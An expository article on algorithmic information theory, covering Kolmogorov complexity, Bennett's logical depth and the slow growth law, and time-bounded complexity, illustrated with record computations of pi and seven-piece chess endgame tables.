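# Logical depth and time-limited complexity: measuring what computation adds

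## Why running a program does not lengthen its shortest description

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed this measure in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, an image or a table of numbers is the size in bits of the smallest program that prints it and then stops. Claude Shannon's information theory, which dates from 1948, deals with random sources rather than single objects. In both theories, a computation can create at most a small amount of information, and some authors conclude from this that a self-improving program without outside data can gain almost nothing. Researchers developed logical depth, time-bounded complexity and several related measures to measure what running a program does add.

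The digits of pi show why people wanted such measures. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) reports that the technology publication StorageReview and the chipmaker Micron computed pi to 314 trillion decimal digits, 14 trillion more than the previous record, in nearly 110 days of nonstop work on a single server. The result fills about 0.3 petabytes of storage. For an earlier run to 12.1 trillion digits, *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* (Yee and Kondo, 2016) lists a single formula, the Chudnovsky series, and adding up its terms took 75 of the 94 days. A plain program for that formula fits in a few kilobytes and, with enough time and memory, would print the same digits as the record run. By the standard measure, the 0.3 petabytes therefore hold hardly more information than those few kilobytes.

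### Universal machines and shortest programs

A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has a description of that computer to read. Every general-purpose programming language amounts to one, if memory is unlimited. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, start from a numbered list of all Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Their universal machine U reads a number i and an input y, and prints whatever machine i would print on y. They fix one such U as the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is then

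K(x) = the smallest |p| for which U(p) = x,

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits. They also require programs to be self-delimiting, so that U can tell from a program's own bits where it ends. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when U has y to read for free.

Consider three strings, each a million bits long.

The first example is a string of a million zeros. A program for it consists of the instruction "print n zeros" and the number n. The instruction has a fixed length, and writing n in self-delimiting form takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + 1 bits, or about 30 bits when n is a million.

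The second string is the first million binary digits of pi. Its program again needs 30 bits for n, plus a fixed part that is somewhat longer because it contains a formula for pi instead of a loop that prints zeros. The string looks like noise and passes most statistical tests for randomness, but its K is low, like that of the zeros.

The third is the record of a million fair coin tosses. A program can always contain the whole string and print it, which takes a million bits plus a few dozen more. Almost certainly, no program is much shorter. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n and fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. Strings without a much shorter program are called incompressible, and in this theory that is what "random" means.

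Conditional complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string from a given input, separates these cases further. Given n, a program of constant length can output the first n digits of pi. Given the record of the coin tosses, a program of constant length can also output the same record with heads and tails swapped, though without that input the shortest program would be about a million bits long.

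### What depends on the choice of machine

K(x) depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose one person measures K with Java programs and another with LISP programs. A Java-to-LISP compiler written in LISP has a fixed length. Putting it in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x, so the LISP complexity exceeds the Java complexity by at most a constant that depends on the compiler but not on x. A compiler in the other direction gives the reverse bound. This result is called the invariance theorem, and it is why nearly every formula in the subject includes "+ O(1)", where O(1) stands for a constant that does not grow with the objects being described.

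The constant can be large enough to matter for short strings. In the comments on *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Daniel Franke pointed out that a LISP whose standard library included a command to print Feigenbaum's constants (two numbers from chaos theory) would give those numbers a very short program. Aaronson granted that the dependence on the machine is a legitimate criticism. It matters less for questions about growth, where one fixes a machine and uses it to measure the string before and after a computation.

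### Why no program computes K

K(x) has an exact definition, but no program can compute it for every x. Suppose a K-calculator existed. A program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least a million bits. If the calculator and the search loop together take 50,000 bits, the whole program takes about 50,030, since specifying the number one million adds only 30. The printed string would then have a program of about 50,030 bits, although the search picked it because it has no program shorter than a million bits. A larger calculator leads to the same contradiction if the threshold is raised, because doubling the threshold adds only about one bit to the program.

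One can, however, approximate K(x) from above. *Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications* (Li and Vitányi, 1990) describes a procedure that runs every program up to a little over the length of x for t steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. As t grows, this length never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). In general, nobody can tell when it has done so, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x. Any file compressor also gives an upper bound, and Aaronson notes that researchers have used gzip in this way to measure the similarity of DNA sequences.

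Another of Aaronson's readers asked whether the complexity of Feigenbaum's constants fell when people learned to calculate them with a short program. Aaronson said it did not, because K is a mathematical property of a string and does not depend on what anyone knows. Likewise, the complexity of pi's first 314 trillion digits was the same before and after StorageReview computed them. This suggests that K will be a poor record of discovery.

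### Joining two programs

The claim that computation adds almost nothing to K has a short proof. Take a string x and a computable function f, meaning a rule that some program can carry out. Let p be a shortest program for x and q a shortest program for f, so that |p| = K(x) and |q| = K(f). Now write a small controlling program g that does the following:

1. read the next program, q, and keep it as a function;
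2. read the program after it, p, and run it to obtain x;
3. apply the function to x, print the result and halt.

The three programs written one after another, g then q then p, form a program for f(x). Its length is |g| + K(f) + K(x), and g is the same for every x and every f. The shortest program for f(x) cannot be longer than this one, and so

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + O(1).

This non-increase law relies on programs being self-delimiting. Without that condition, as Li and Vitányi explain, the machine receives the joined programs as a single string of bits and cannot determine where the first one ends. Marking the boundary takes extra bits, roughly the logarithm of the length of the shorter program.

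The bound is the same whether the function f finishes in a microsecond or runs for 110 days, because the proof does not involve running time.

The law is simplest for a closed program, which is a deterministic program that receives no input or random bits after it starts. Such a program is itself a description of its final output. A closed program of four kilobytes (32,768 bits) can therefore print a petabyte of data whose complexity is at most 32,768 bits plus a constant. Describing what the program has produced after n steps also requires specifying n, which adds about log n bits. Arguments about self-improving programs depend on this small term.

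Complexity can also fall, for example when f replaces every string with a single zero. It can rise considerably if f is itself long, but the extra bits then come from f, which had to be supplied from outside. The other way to raise complexity considerably is to use random bits. A short program that prints the results of a million coin tosses will almost certainly produce output with a complexity of about a million bits.

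Those bits are of little use for learning about anything in particular. Grünwald and Vitányi define the information in x about y as K(y) − K(y|x*), where x* is the shortest program for x. This is the number of bits that x saves in a description of y. Applying a deterministic function f to x can raise this quantity by at most K(f) + O(1). If the processing can also use random bits, the probability of gaining d bits is on the order of 2⁻ᵈ, so a 30-bit gain has a probability of about one in a billion, up to a constant factor. Leonid Levin gave the first proofs. *Computational Depth*, by Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, takes a remark of his as its epigraph: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime."

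### Entropy and the data processing inequality

Shannon's theory reaches a parallel result from a different starting point. It assigns information to a random source X, which produces outcome x with probability p(x). The entropy of the source is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log 1/p(x),

and this is, to within one bit, the average length of the best code for its outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a million tosses have a million. A source that always prints the first million digits of pi has an entropy of zero, because its output is never in doubt. The two theories can disagree sharply about a single object: a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if both messages are enormously complex. On average they come together. For any source with computable probabilities, Grünwald and Vitányi show that the expected complexity of an outcome lies between the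 entropy and the entropy plus the complexity of the probability distribution itself, give or take a constant.

A deterministic function may merge two outcomes into one but can never split one into two, so it cannot raise entropy. The more general statement concerns mutual information, I(X;Y), which is the average number of bits that knowing Y saves in a description of X. The data processing inequality is

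I(X; f(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y).

If X is a patient's illness and Y is the result of a blood test, no analysis of the result can contain more information about the illness than the result itself does. The inequality also holds when the analysis uses randomness.

Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories both assume that the observer, meaning whoever must describe or predict the data, has unlimited computing time. Suppose an observer receives only the product of two large random primes. In Shannon's terms, nothing about the primes remains uncertain, because the product determines them. In Kolmogorov's terms, describing the primes given the product takes a constant number of bits, because a short program can try every possible divisor. For primes of a few hundred digits, that program would run for far longer than the age of the universe, but neither theory's measure includes running time. The same assumption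 makes a reversible function f and its inverse equally complex, up to a constant, because a program can undo f by running it on every input until the right output appears.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) attribute the puzzle to this assumption. They compare the inequalities for K, entropy and mutual information with practices that seem to contradict them, such as mathematicians deriving new theorems from old axioms, or the game-playing system AlphaZero learning strong chess from the rules alone. They don't dispute the inequalities, but object that they describe an observer who has already drawn every consequence of the data, which nobody has. In *Computation and Civilization*, Charles Bennett (2013) uses the phrase "the irony of inscrutability" for the ordinary situation in which people have the information they need but lack the computing power to use it.

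### What K leaves out

K is highest for random strings, which is reason enough to be careful about reading it as a measure of value. A million coin tosses have a far higher K than a million digits of pi. They would also have a higher K than a million bits of English prose, which has regularities that a program can exploit. Antunes and colleagues point out that the theory counts random strings as full of information, even though that information may be of no use for computing anything else.

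K also doesn't measure how much computation it takes to produce a string. Computing 314 trillion digits of pi took 110 days, and printing 314 trillion zeros would take a fraction of that time, but the two strings differ in K only by the length of a formula. A random string has the highest K, yet its shortest program produces it quickly because the program mostly just copies it out.

These omissions also matter for arguments about subjects other than pi. An information ceiling is a theorem that a computation cannot raise some measure of information by more than a stated amount, or an argument built on such a theorem. For example, the non-increase law puts a ceiling on the K of every later version of a closed program that rewrites itself. That mathematics is sound, but concluding that the program can barely improve requires the further premise that whatever makes a later version better must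 be reflected in its K.

The pi record gives some reason to doubt that premise. A server with the digits on its disks can return the 200-trillionth after a single read, while a server that stores only the formula would need weeks to compute it. Yet the contents of the two servers have nearly the same K. If a long computation hardly changes K, what does it change, and how far does the answer weaken arguments that K limits self-improvement?

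## The digits of pi, the halting table and Chaitin's Omega: logical depth

Bennett's answer is that a long computation can leave a result that no fast process could plausibly have produced. He calls the length of such a computation the result's logical depth. His *Dissipation, Information, Computational Complexity and the Definition of Organization* describes it informally as the number of steps on the deductive or causal path from a thing's plausible origin to the thing itself. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes an early printed account that describes a deep structure as "superficially random but subtly redundant". Ang Li's *There is a deep 1-generic set* (2024) gives a mathematics paper as an everyday example. The theorems follow from the basic definitions, so a short program could in principle find them, but rediscovering them might take a very long time.

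### Programs as rival explanations

Every string has many programs. For a million binary digits of pi, one program contains a formula and another simply contains the digits and copies them out. The copying program is faster and far longer. Bennett treats all the programs for x as rival explanations of how x came about. He discounts an explanation if its program contains redundancy, because some shorter program could then have produced that program. Formally, a program p is compressible by s bits if K(p) ≤ |p| − s, and Bennett counts those s bits as ad hoc assumptions. His definition, as he gives it in the 2012 blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, is:

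x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints x in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits.

The logical depth of x at significance level s is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and cannot be compressed by s bits. The copying program for a million digits of pi can be compressed by nearly a million bits, so it does not count at any moderate significance level.

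For most purposes, a simpler definition is enough, in which the depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and has length at most K(x) + s. Any such program p is nearly incompressible, since a much shorter program for p would give a much shorter program for x.

The reverse can fail. Suppose a randomised algorithm uses a thousand coin tosses, and half of all possible sequences of tosses lead it quickly to the same output x. Writing one successful sequence into the algorithm gives a fast program for x that is a thousand bits longer than the algorithm alone. The simpler version excludes this program because of its length. Bennett's version accepts it, because a typical sequence of tosses is incompressible and choosing one that works is not ad hoc when half of them do. It is unclear whether the difference ever matters. Bennett says in *Complexity in the Universe* that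 it is possible, but unproven, that some objects have a high chance of arising quickly even though no single program for them is both short and fast.

That paper also defines depth by probabilities. Imagine a monkey typing random bits into a universal computer. Let P(x) be the probability that the resulting program prints x and halts, and P_t(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

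P_t(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

In other words, of all the random computations that produce x, fewer than one in 2ᵇ finish within t steps. Bennett treats this as a statistical test of the null hypothesis that x originated in fewer than t steps. With b = 20, one rejects that hypothesis at odds of about a million to one.

The two definitions nearly coincide, by an argument that goes back to a lemma of Bennett's. The shortest program for x, which has K(x) bits, can be used to list all the programs that print x within t steps, provided that t itself has a short description. These programs have total probability P_t(x), so a good code can pick out any one of them, p, with |p| − log 1/P_t(x) further bits. The resulting description of p has K(x) + |p| − log 1/P_t(x) bits. Since K(x) equals log 1/P(x) up to a constant, this comes to |p| − b when P_t(x) is 2⁻ᵇ times P(x), so each of the programs can be compressed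 by b bits, up to a constant. *On the rate of decrease in logical depth* (Antunes, Souto and Vitányi, 2017) gives a short proof that changing from one definition to the other shifts the significance level by a constant in one direction and by roughly log s bits in the other.

### Why depth needs a significance level

The definition of depth allows for programs slightly longer than the shortest one, although using only the shortest program's running time would be simpler. A program one bit longer might be a billion times faster, and the extra bit is very weak evidence against it, since a random typist would produce the longer program half as often as the shorter one. Which program is shorter could also depend on an arbitrary detail of the universal machine. With s = 20, every program with up to 20 surplus bits counts as a plausible origin, so x counts as deep only if a fast process is about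 a million times less likely than the slow one.

If s is too large, on the other hand, every string is shallow. The copying program for an n-bit string x is about n − K(x) bits longer than the shortest program for x. Once s exceeds that difference, copying counts as an acceptable explanation of x.

Depth also differs from age. Bennett's example is a rock whose isotopes show that it solidified long ago. If a computer could simulate the aging quickly, the rock has little depth, because its history was long but uneventful. Similarly, the record computation of pi took 110 days, but the depth of the digits depends on how much of that work any plausible program would have to do.

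### From a row of zeros to Omega

| Object | K | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | about 30 bits plus a constant | shallow |
| A million coin tosses | about a million bits | shallow |
| A million binary digits of pi, from the 200-trillionth on | about 90 bits plus a formula for pi | probably deep, unproven |
| Bennett's constructed N-bit string | log N plus a constant | at least 2ᴺ steps, proven |
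| The table of which of the first n programs halt | of the order of log n | beyond every computable time limit, proven |
| The first m bits of Omega | about m bits | shallow |

The zeros and the coin tosses are shallow for opposite reasons. A loop that prints zeros is very short and very fast. A program that contains the tosses and prints them is also fast, and no other program for them is much shorter. Moser and Stephan (2017), in *Depth, Highness and DNR degrees*, describe what the two strings have in common in terms of compression. Extra time doesn't help a compressor shorten either string, whereas a deep string can be compressed further the more time the compressor has.

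Bennett's example for pi was the second million digits. They look random and no known program for them is both small and fast, but a small, slow program can compute the first two million digits and discard the first million. Modern computers do this in seconds, so the table uses a much later stretch. Specifying that stretch takes about 60 bits for the starting position and 30 for the length, and computing it by the methods of the record run would take weeks. Those weeks are an upper bound on the depth if the program is within s bits of the shortest, but nobody has a matching lower bound. A compact formula that gives remote digits of pi quickly may exist, and finding it would show that the digits are fairly shallow.

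Some strings are provably deep. Bennett describes a program that simulates all computations of fewer than 2ᴺ steps and prints the first N-bit string x that these computations produce with a total probability below 2⁻ᴺᐟ². Such a string must exist, because there are 2ᴺ strings of this length and at most 2ᴺᐟ² of them can reach that probability. The program is only log N + c bits long, so P(x) is at least about 2⁻⁽ˡᵒᵍ ᴺ ⁺ ᶜ⁾. Dividing one probability by the other shows that x is 2ᴺ-deep with about N/2 − log N − c bits of confidence. For N = 10,000 this is nearly 5,000 bits, less the constant. The program needs exponential memory and doubly exponential time, so it cannot produce the string in practice.

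The halting table is a list of zeros and ones in which entry i is 1 if program i eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can produce the whole infinite table. *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, by Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz, explains that its first n entries nevertheless have a very short description. Someone who knows only how many of the first n programs halt can run all of them in parallel and wait until that many have stopped. Those still running will never stop. The count takes about log n bits, so a table of a trillion entries has a K of a few dozen bits plus a constant. But the wait lasts until the slowest halting program on the list stops, and that time grows faster than any computable function of n.

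Omega is the probability that a random program halts. Chaitin defined it as the sum of 2⁻|ᵖ| over all halting programs p, a number between 0 and 1. Its first m binary digits are enough to decide which programs of up to m bits halt:

1. Read the m digits as a fraction w, which lies below Omega by less than 2⁻ᵐ.
2. Run all programs in parallel and add 2⁻|ᵖ| to a running total whenever a program p halts.
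3. Stop when the total reaches w. The programs that have yet to halt can now add less than 2⁻ᵐ between them, while a single program of m bits or fewer would add at least 2⁻ᵐ. Every program of that length that is still running will therefore run forever.

Forty digits of Omega thus contain the same information as a halting table with an entry for each of the roughly two trillion bit strings of up to 40 bits. Given the first m digits, a short program could list the halting programs of up to m bits and print the first string that none of them prints. That string has a complexity above m, so the m digits must have a complexity of at least m minus a constant, which means they can be compressed by at most a constant number of bits. Omega is therefore random in the same sense as a record of coin tosses. It is also shallow for the same reason, because a program that copies out its digits is fast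 and no program for them is much shorter.

### Wise and ambitious objects

The halting table and the digits of Omega determine each other and have nearly the same K, but it takes much longer to get an answer from Omega. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Looking up that program's entry in the table settles the conjecture. Using Omega's digits instead requires running the parallel search first, and no computable function bounds how long that takes.

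Bennett calls a deep object "wise" if a large and interesting family of other deep objects are shallow relative to it, meaning that a short program can quickly derive them from it. The halting table is his leading example. He calls an object "ambitious" if a universal computer given it as input runs for a long time and then halts. The digits of Omega preceded by the search procedure are ambitious, and so is the shortest program for any deep object. An ambitious object determines a long computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried it out, and it may be perfectly random.

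Of the two servers at the end of the previous section, the one that stores only a formula for pi holds an ambitious program. The one that stores the digits holds the outcome, which is deep if there is no shortcut for computing them. More generally, a closed program that will run for years is at best ambitious when it starts, and its final output may be deep, although K has hardly changed. Pi's digits are probably not wise, however, because having them makes few other hard problems easy.

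### The slow growth law

Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process with random bits can do so only with small probability. The proof starts from the same construction as the proof of the non-increase law for K.

Let q be a program that turns x into y in r steps. Suppose x is shallow, so that some program p prints x in d steps and p cannot be compressed by s bits. With the small controlling program g in front, as before, the joined program g, q, p prints y in about d + r steps.

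It remains to check that the joined program is a plausible origin of y. A fixed program can strip g and q from the front and recover p, because both are self-delimiting. A very short description of the joined program would therefore give a very short description of p, which by assumption does not exist. In symbols,

K(gqp) ≥ K(p) − c > |p| − s − c = |gqp| − (s + |g| + |q| + c).

So y has a program that runs in about d + r steps and cannot be compressed by s + |q| bits plus a constant. Therefore, if y is much deeper than r steps at that significance level, the input x must already have been deep.

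For example, suppose a 1,000-bit process runs for one minute. If its output is a year deep at a significance of 1,100 bits plus the constant, then its input was a year minus one minute deep at a significance of 100 bits.

The proof shows why Bennett measures the compressibility of programs rather than comparing their lengths with K(y). A process might discard most of x and leave a much simpler y. The joined program would then be far longer than the shortest program for y, so the simpler definition would exclude it even though it contains no redundancy. The bound weakens as q gets longer, as it should, because a long program might contain a copy of y.

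If the process also uses random bits, they are appended to the program. The chance that a random string can be compressed by k bits, given everything before it, is about 2⁻ᵏ. The chance of producing something deep at k further bits of significance also falls roughly as 2⁻ᵏ.

The slow growth law and the non-increase law both limit what computation can do, but only the slow growth law involves the running time r. Under it, a one-second process can add at most a second of depth, while a hundred-year process can add up to a hundred years. A closed program can therefore keep gaining depth for as long as it runs, up to the busy beaver limit, which is the longest time a halting program of its size can run.

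The law also explains why the halting table is deep. For each position in Bennett's constructed string of N bits, a small program can carry out the construction and halt only if the bit there is 1. The table's entries for these N programs spell out the whole string, and looking them up is fast, so the table must be about as deep as the string. Since the construction works with any computable time limit in place of 2ᴺ, the table is deeper than every such limit.

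Such statements are easier to make about infinite sequences, where additive constants no longer matter. Juedes and colleagues call a sequence strongly deep if, for every computable time limit t and every constant c, all but finitely many of its beginnings are more than t(n) steps deep at significance c, where n is the length of the beginning. By the slow growth law for sequences, a program running within a computable time limit can compute a strongly deep sequence only from a sequence that is already strongly deep.

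Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, give a proof of this that takes less than a page. They write m(x) for a probability of the unlimited kind and p(x) for any probability assignment that a program can compute. A sequence is strongly deep if m/p grows without bound along its beginnings for every choice of p. Now let F be a computable process that can send only finitely many inputs to any one output, and suppose a program can list them. For an output y, let q(y) be the sum of p over all inputs that F sends to y. This q is again computable. Consider the function

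m(F(x)) / q(F(x)) · p(x).

The function p(x)m(F(x))/q(F(x)) sums to m(y) over all inputs x that F maps to y, so its total over all inputs is at most 1. The universal assignment m is, up to a constant factor, at least as large as every such function that a program can approximate from below. Hence m(F(x))/q(F(x)) is at most a constant times m(x)/p(x), so F can raise the ratio by at most a constant factor.

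The law needs self-delimiting programs. Moser and Stephan show that it fails for a version of depth that uses ordinary programs without built-in ends. They find sequences that are not deep in that sense, even though each can quickly compute, and be computed from, sequences that are deep.

### How depth spreads

The slow growth law allows a fast process to pass on depth it received. A computer can copy a deep file in seconds, and the copy is also deep. Bennett's biological example is a flask of sterile nutrient solution. The second law of thermodynamics allows the solution to turn into a bacterial culture, which has less free energy, but this does not happen by itself in any reasonable time. If someone adds one bacterium, however, bacteria soon fill the flask. On Bennett's account, nearly all the increase in depth comes with that first cell, which carries evidence of billions of years of evolution.

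An object's depth hardly depends on its size. Padding a string with zeros or random digits leaves its depth about the same, and a small fossil can be evidence of an arbitrarily long history. During a lecture, Bennett held up a beer-can pull-tab he had found outside the hotel. He argued that it made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilisation that had produced the beer, since nothing like it would plausibly exist otherwise. If he is right, depth is a poor guide to an object's merit. A deep object has a long computation somewhere in its history, but it need not have performed that computation itself.

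Two shallow strings can form a deep pair. Let x be a deep string and r a random string of the same length, and let y be the string that has a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 elsewhere. Then y is as random as r, so each is shallow on its own. The pair is deep because comparing the two strings bit by bit quickly gives x. Bennett calls r and y deep relative to each other. Moser and Stephan prove a counterpart for infinite sequences: there are two random sequences whose interleaved bits form a deep sequence.

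### Is a deep object useful?

Because the halting table contains so little information as measured by K, Bennett suggested that its usefulness comes from its depth. Juedes and colleagues turned this into a theorem about decidable sequences, those that some program can compute in full. Such a sequence can encode the answers to any computable yes-or-no problem, and no single time limit covers the computation of all of them. Given the halting table, programs can compute every decidable sequence in polynomial time. Given a random sequence instead, they can compute in polynomial time only the decidable sequences that a fast program could already compute using coin tosses.

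"Computational Depth and Reducibility" (Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz, 1994) calls a sequence x weakly useful if programs with access to x can compute a non-negligible share of all decidable sequences within a single computable time limit. A share is negligible if it has measure zero in a version of measure theory adapted to decidable sequences. The paper's main theorem is that every weakly useful sequence is strongly deep.

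The proof uses the slow growth law. For any computable time limit, almost every decidable sequence is deep relative to that limit, meaning that programs that must run within it need many more bits to produce the sequence than programs with no time limit. A weakly useful x makes a non-negligible share of the decidable sequences quick to compute, so at least one of those is deep relative to the limit. By the slow growth law, x is then deep relative to a somewhat lower limit. Since this holds for every computable time limit, x is strongly deep.

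Neither this theorem nor strong depth applies directly to what a closed program prints. Bennett had already proved that no decidable sequence is strongly deep, however slow its program. For any one time limit, some closed program prints a sequence that is deep relative to that limit, but no closed program prints one that is deep relative to every limit. Bienvenu and Porter prove that the probability of computing a strongly deep sequence from coin tosses is also zero, whatever the program, although the probability is positive for depth at a single fixed time limit and margin.

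The converse of the theorem, that every deep object is useful, would matter more in practice, because one could then show that a long computation had been worthwhile by showing that its result was deep. But the converse looks doubtful, since Bennett's constructed string is enormously deep and has no evident use. For infinite sequences, two published results together show that the converse is false. Moser and Stephan prove that every weakly useful sequence can compute either a function that eventually exceeds every computable function or a function whose value at each e differs from the output of program e on input e. Bienvenu and Porter cite a strongly deep sequence, due to Downey, McInerney and Ng, that can compute neither kind of function, so this sequence is deep but not weakly useful.

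The converse comes closer to holding when depth is very large. Moser and Stephan also consider sequences for which extra time always saves a fixed fraction of the length, such as a tenth of the bits, rather than a slowly growing number of bits. Each such sequence can compute a function that outgrows every computable function. A result of Juedes and colleagues then implies that the sequence and some weakly useful sequence can each compute the other, given unlimited time. But the conversion may take far too long to help.

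Most known strongly deep sequences are related to the halting table. Bienvenu and Porter show that a table of any non-trivial property of what programs do, such as whether they halt on every input, is strongly deep. *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* (2022) notes the same for any table that assigns true or false to every statement of arithmetic consistently with the standard axioms. These tables are uncomputable, so the finite results about running time are more relevant to programs that people might actually run.

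### What nobody can compute or prove about depth

Logical depth is uncomputable because K is, but it is easier to prove that a string is deep than that it is shallow. To prove that x is d-deep, one lists the programs that print it in fewer than d steps, of which only finitely many could matter, and finds a shorter description of each. This takes exponential effort but is possible in principle. To prove that x is shallow, one must show that some fast program has no much shorter description, and in general no proof of that exists. A string that looks random may be the output of a small program that is still running. Bennett sees the same situation in science, where unexplained phenomena seem more random and less deep than they are.

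Lower bounds on the depth of natural objects are also hard to prove. A computer with N bits of memory can run for about 2ᴺ steps before it repeats itself, so it might produce objects of exponential depth, but nobody has proved that any such machine produces depth greater than a polynomial in N. A proof would have to show that some long computations in a small memory have no shortcut, which is the open question of whether the complexity classes P and PSPACE differ. Most complexity theorists believe they do. Bennett points out that exponential depth would also follow if secure pseudorandom generators exist, as most cryptographers assume.

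Depth depends on the choice of machine more than K does. Switching machines changes K by at most an additive constant, but one machine may need t² + 4t + 23 steps where another takes t, so depths on different machines agree only up to a polynomial. Bennett told an audience member that a message should be longer than a few thousand bits for the definition to be reasonably robust.

Finally, a string's depth can change abruptly with the significance level s. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi show this with an averaging argument. For each length n, they consider the string whose shortest program takes longest to run. Its depth at the lowest significance levels grows faster than any computable function of n. At a level slightly over n bits, the program that copies out the string counts, so the depth is modest. The two levels are only about n one-bit steps apart, so at least one step must lower the depth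 by an amount that also grows faster than any computable function of n. A single figure for the depth of such a string therefore means little without the value of s, and it should preferably be given with the depths at the levels on either side.

One response has been to use weaker definitions. *Feasible Depth* introduces two, which replace the universal computer with finite-state machines or polynomial-time programs. Another response is to estimate depth from data by compressing an image without loss, treating the compressed file as a substitute for the shortest program, and measuring how long it takes to decompress.

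The decompression time would be an upper bound on depth if the compressed file were at most s bits longer than the shortest program, but there is no general way to confirm this. Common compressors also detect only regularities that a decompressor can restore quickly, so they miss the regularities that make an object deep. They would store an image whose pixels were late digits of pi almost uncompressed, and it would decompress as fast as an image made from coin tosses.

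## A chess endgame table: the extra bits a time limit creates

A chess endgame table lists every position with up to a certain number of pieces and records who wins with perfect play and how far off the win is. The table follows from the rules of chess alone, so a short program can produce it, but producing a large table this way takes months. Anyone who wants an answer during a game has to store the table beforehand. Logical depth measures the time a short program needs. One can also set a time limit and count the extra bits a description needs to meet it. Endgame tables allow a rough estimate of that number.

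The largest complete set of endgame tables covers positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. Bojun Guo generated the seven-piece tables in 2018 with Syzygy, a program by Ronald de Man. Haworth (2019) reports in *Chess Endgame News* that the work ran from May to August on two servers, one with 176 processor threads and a terabyte of memory, the other with 384 threads and 1.5 terabytes. But revoof writes in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the announcement on the chess site Lichess, that it took exactly five months. The files take up 18.4 terabytes and cover about 424 trillion positions, or roughly 0.35 bits per position.

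### Building the table backwards

De Man explained his method in 2022 in Gomboc's forum thread *endgame table generation*. The program handles one combination of pieces at a time and keeps two arrays in memory, one for positions with White to move and one for Black. The two kings can stand in 462 ways, not counting mirror images, and each other piece can stand on any of 64 squares. For seven different pieces with no pawns, each array therefore needs 462 × 64⁵ entries, or about 496 billion. At one byte per entry, the two arrays fill about a terabyte.

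The program then works backwards from the end of the game:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the side to move. Look up the result of every possible capture in the tables for fewer pieces, which must already exist.
2. From each lost position, take back one move by the opponent in every possible way. Each position reached like this is a win for the opponent, who is now to move.
3. From each new win, take back one move by the other side. The resulting position may be lost, so try every legal move from it. If they all lead to wins for the opponent, mark it as lost.
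4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round finds nothing new. The positions still unmarked are draws.

In the longest seven-piece ending, the defender can delay White's winning capture for 1,034 half-moves, so the program needs more than 500 rounds to reach it. Lichess' *Op1* (2026) explains that because pawns can turn into other pieces, the tables without pawns must come first, then those with one pawn, and so on. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), De Man, who posts as syzygy, counts 1,001 combinations of seven pieces.

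### A short program and 18.4 terabytes

*A Simple EGTB Generator* (Muller, 2006) contains a program of this kind, written in about 17,000 characters of C, or 136,000 bits. It handles only pawnless endings with at most five pieces, and it solves a five-piece ending in a few minutes. A seven-piece generator also has to deal with pawns, the rule that fifty moves without a capture or pawn move make a draw, and the compression of the files. A megabyte, or 8 million bits, is ample for such a program. The K of the seven-piece table is therefore at most 8 million bits plus a constant, although its files contain about 147 trillion bits. K is probably much lower, since the shortest program can use any amount of time and memory.

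Adding an eighth piece would hardly change the program, but De Man estimates that the complete eight-piece files would take up 1.5 to 2 petabytes, and he doesn't expect anyone to finish them before the end of 2030. Marc Bourzutschky has generated a useful part of them, covering positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path. He and Niklas Fiekas shipped these 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes) from the United States to Lichess on three hard drives, and the upload at the other end took two weeks. They could have emailed a generator instead, but Lichess would then have had to repeat the computation.

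Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity takes this difference into account. For a time limit t, it is

K^t(x) = the smallest |p| for which U(p) = x within t steps,

where t usually depends on the length of x. A program that meets the limit is still a program for x, so K^t(x) is never less than K(x). Antunes and colleagues (Lance Fortnow, Dieter van Melkebeek and N. V. Vinodchandran) call the difference computational depth:

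depth^t(x) = K^t(x) − K(x).

A time limit of about a day is long enough to copy 18.4 terabytes from disks but far too short to generate them. The shortest known program that meets this limit contains the files and prints them, so K^t is at most about 147 trillion bits. If no much shorter program can print the table in a day, the table's computational depth at that limit is also about 147 trillion bits. Uncertainty about K changes this figure by at most 8 million bits.

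That lower bound on K^t is plausible but unproven. Unlike K, K^t can in principle be computed exactly by running every candidate program for t steps, but here that would mean trying about 2 to the power of 147 trillion candidates. The known upper bound keeps falling. An older set of seven-piece tables, from the Lomonosov supercomputer, takes up 100 terabytes, though it records a different measure of distance. De Man's new file format compresses better than the one Guo used. Revoof notes that endings with six pieces against one make up only 1% of the set, because lopsided endings are easy to compress. A program can also store less and calculate a little. Muller's table stores one bit for each position with White to move and uses a short search to find the best defence. A proof of the lower bound would have to rule out every such mixture of storage and calculation.

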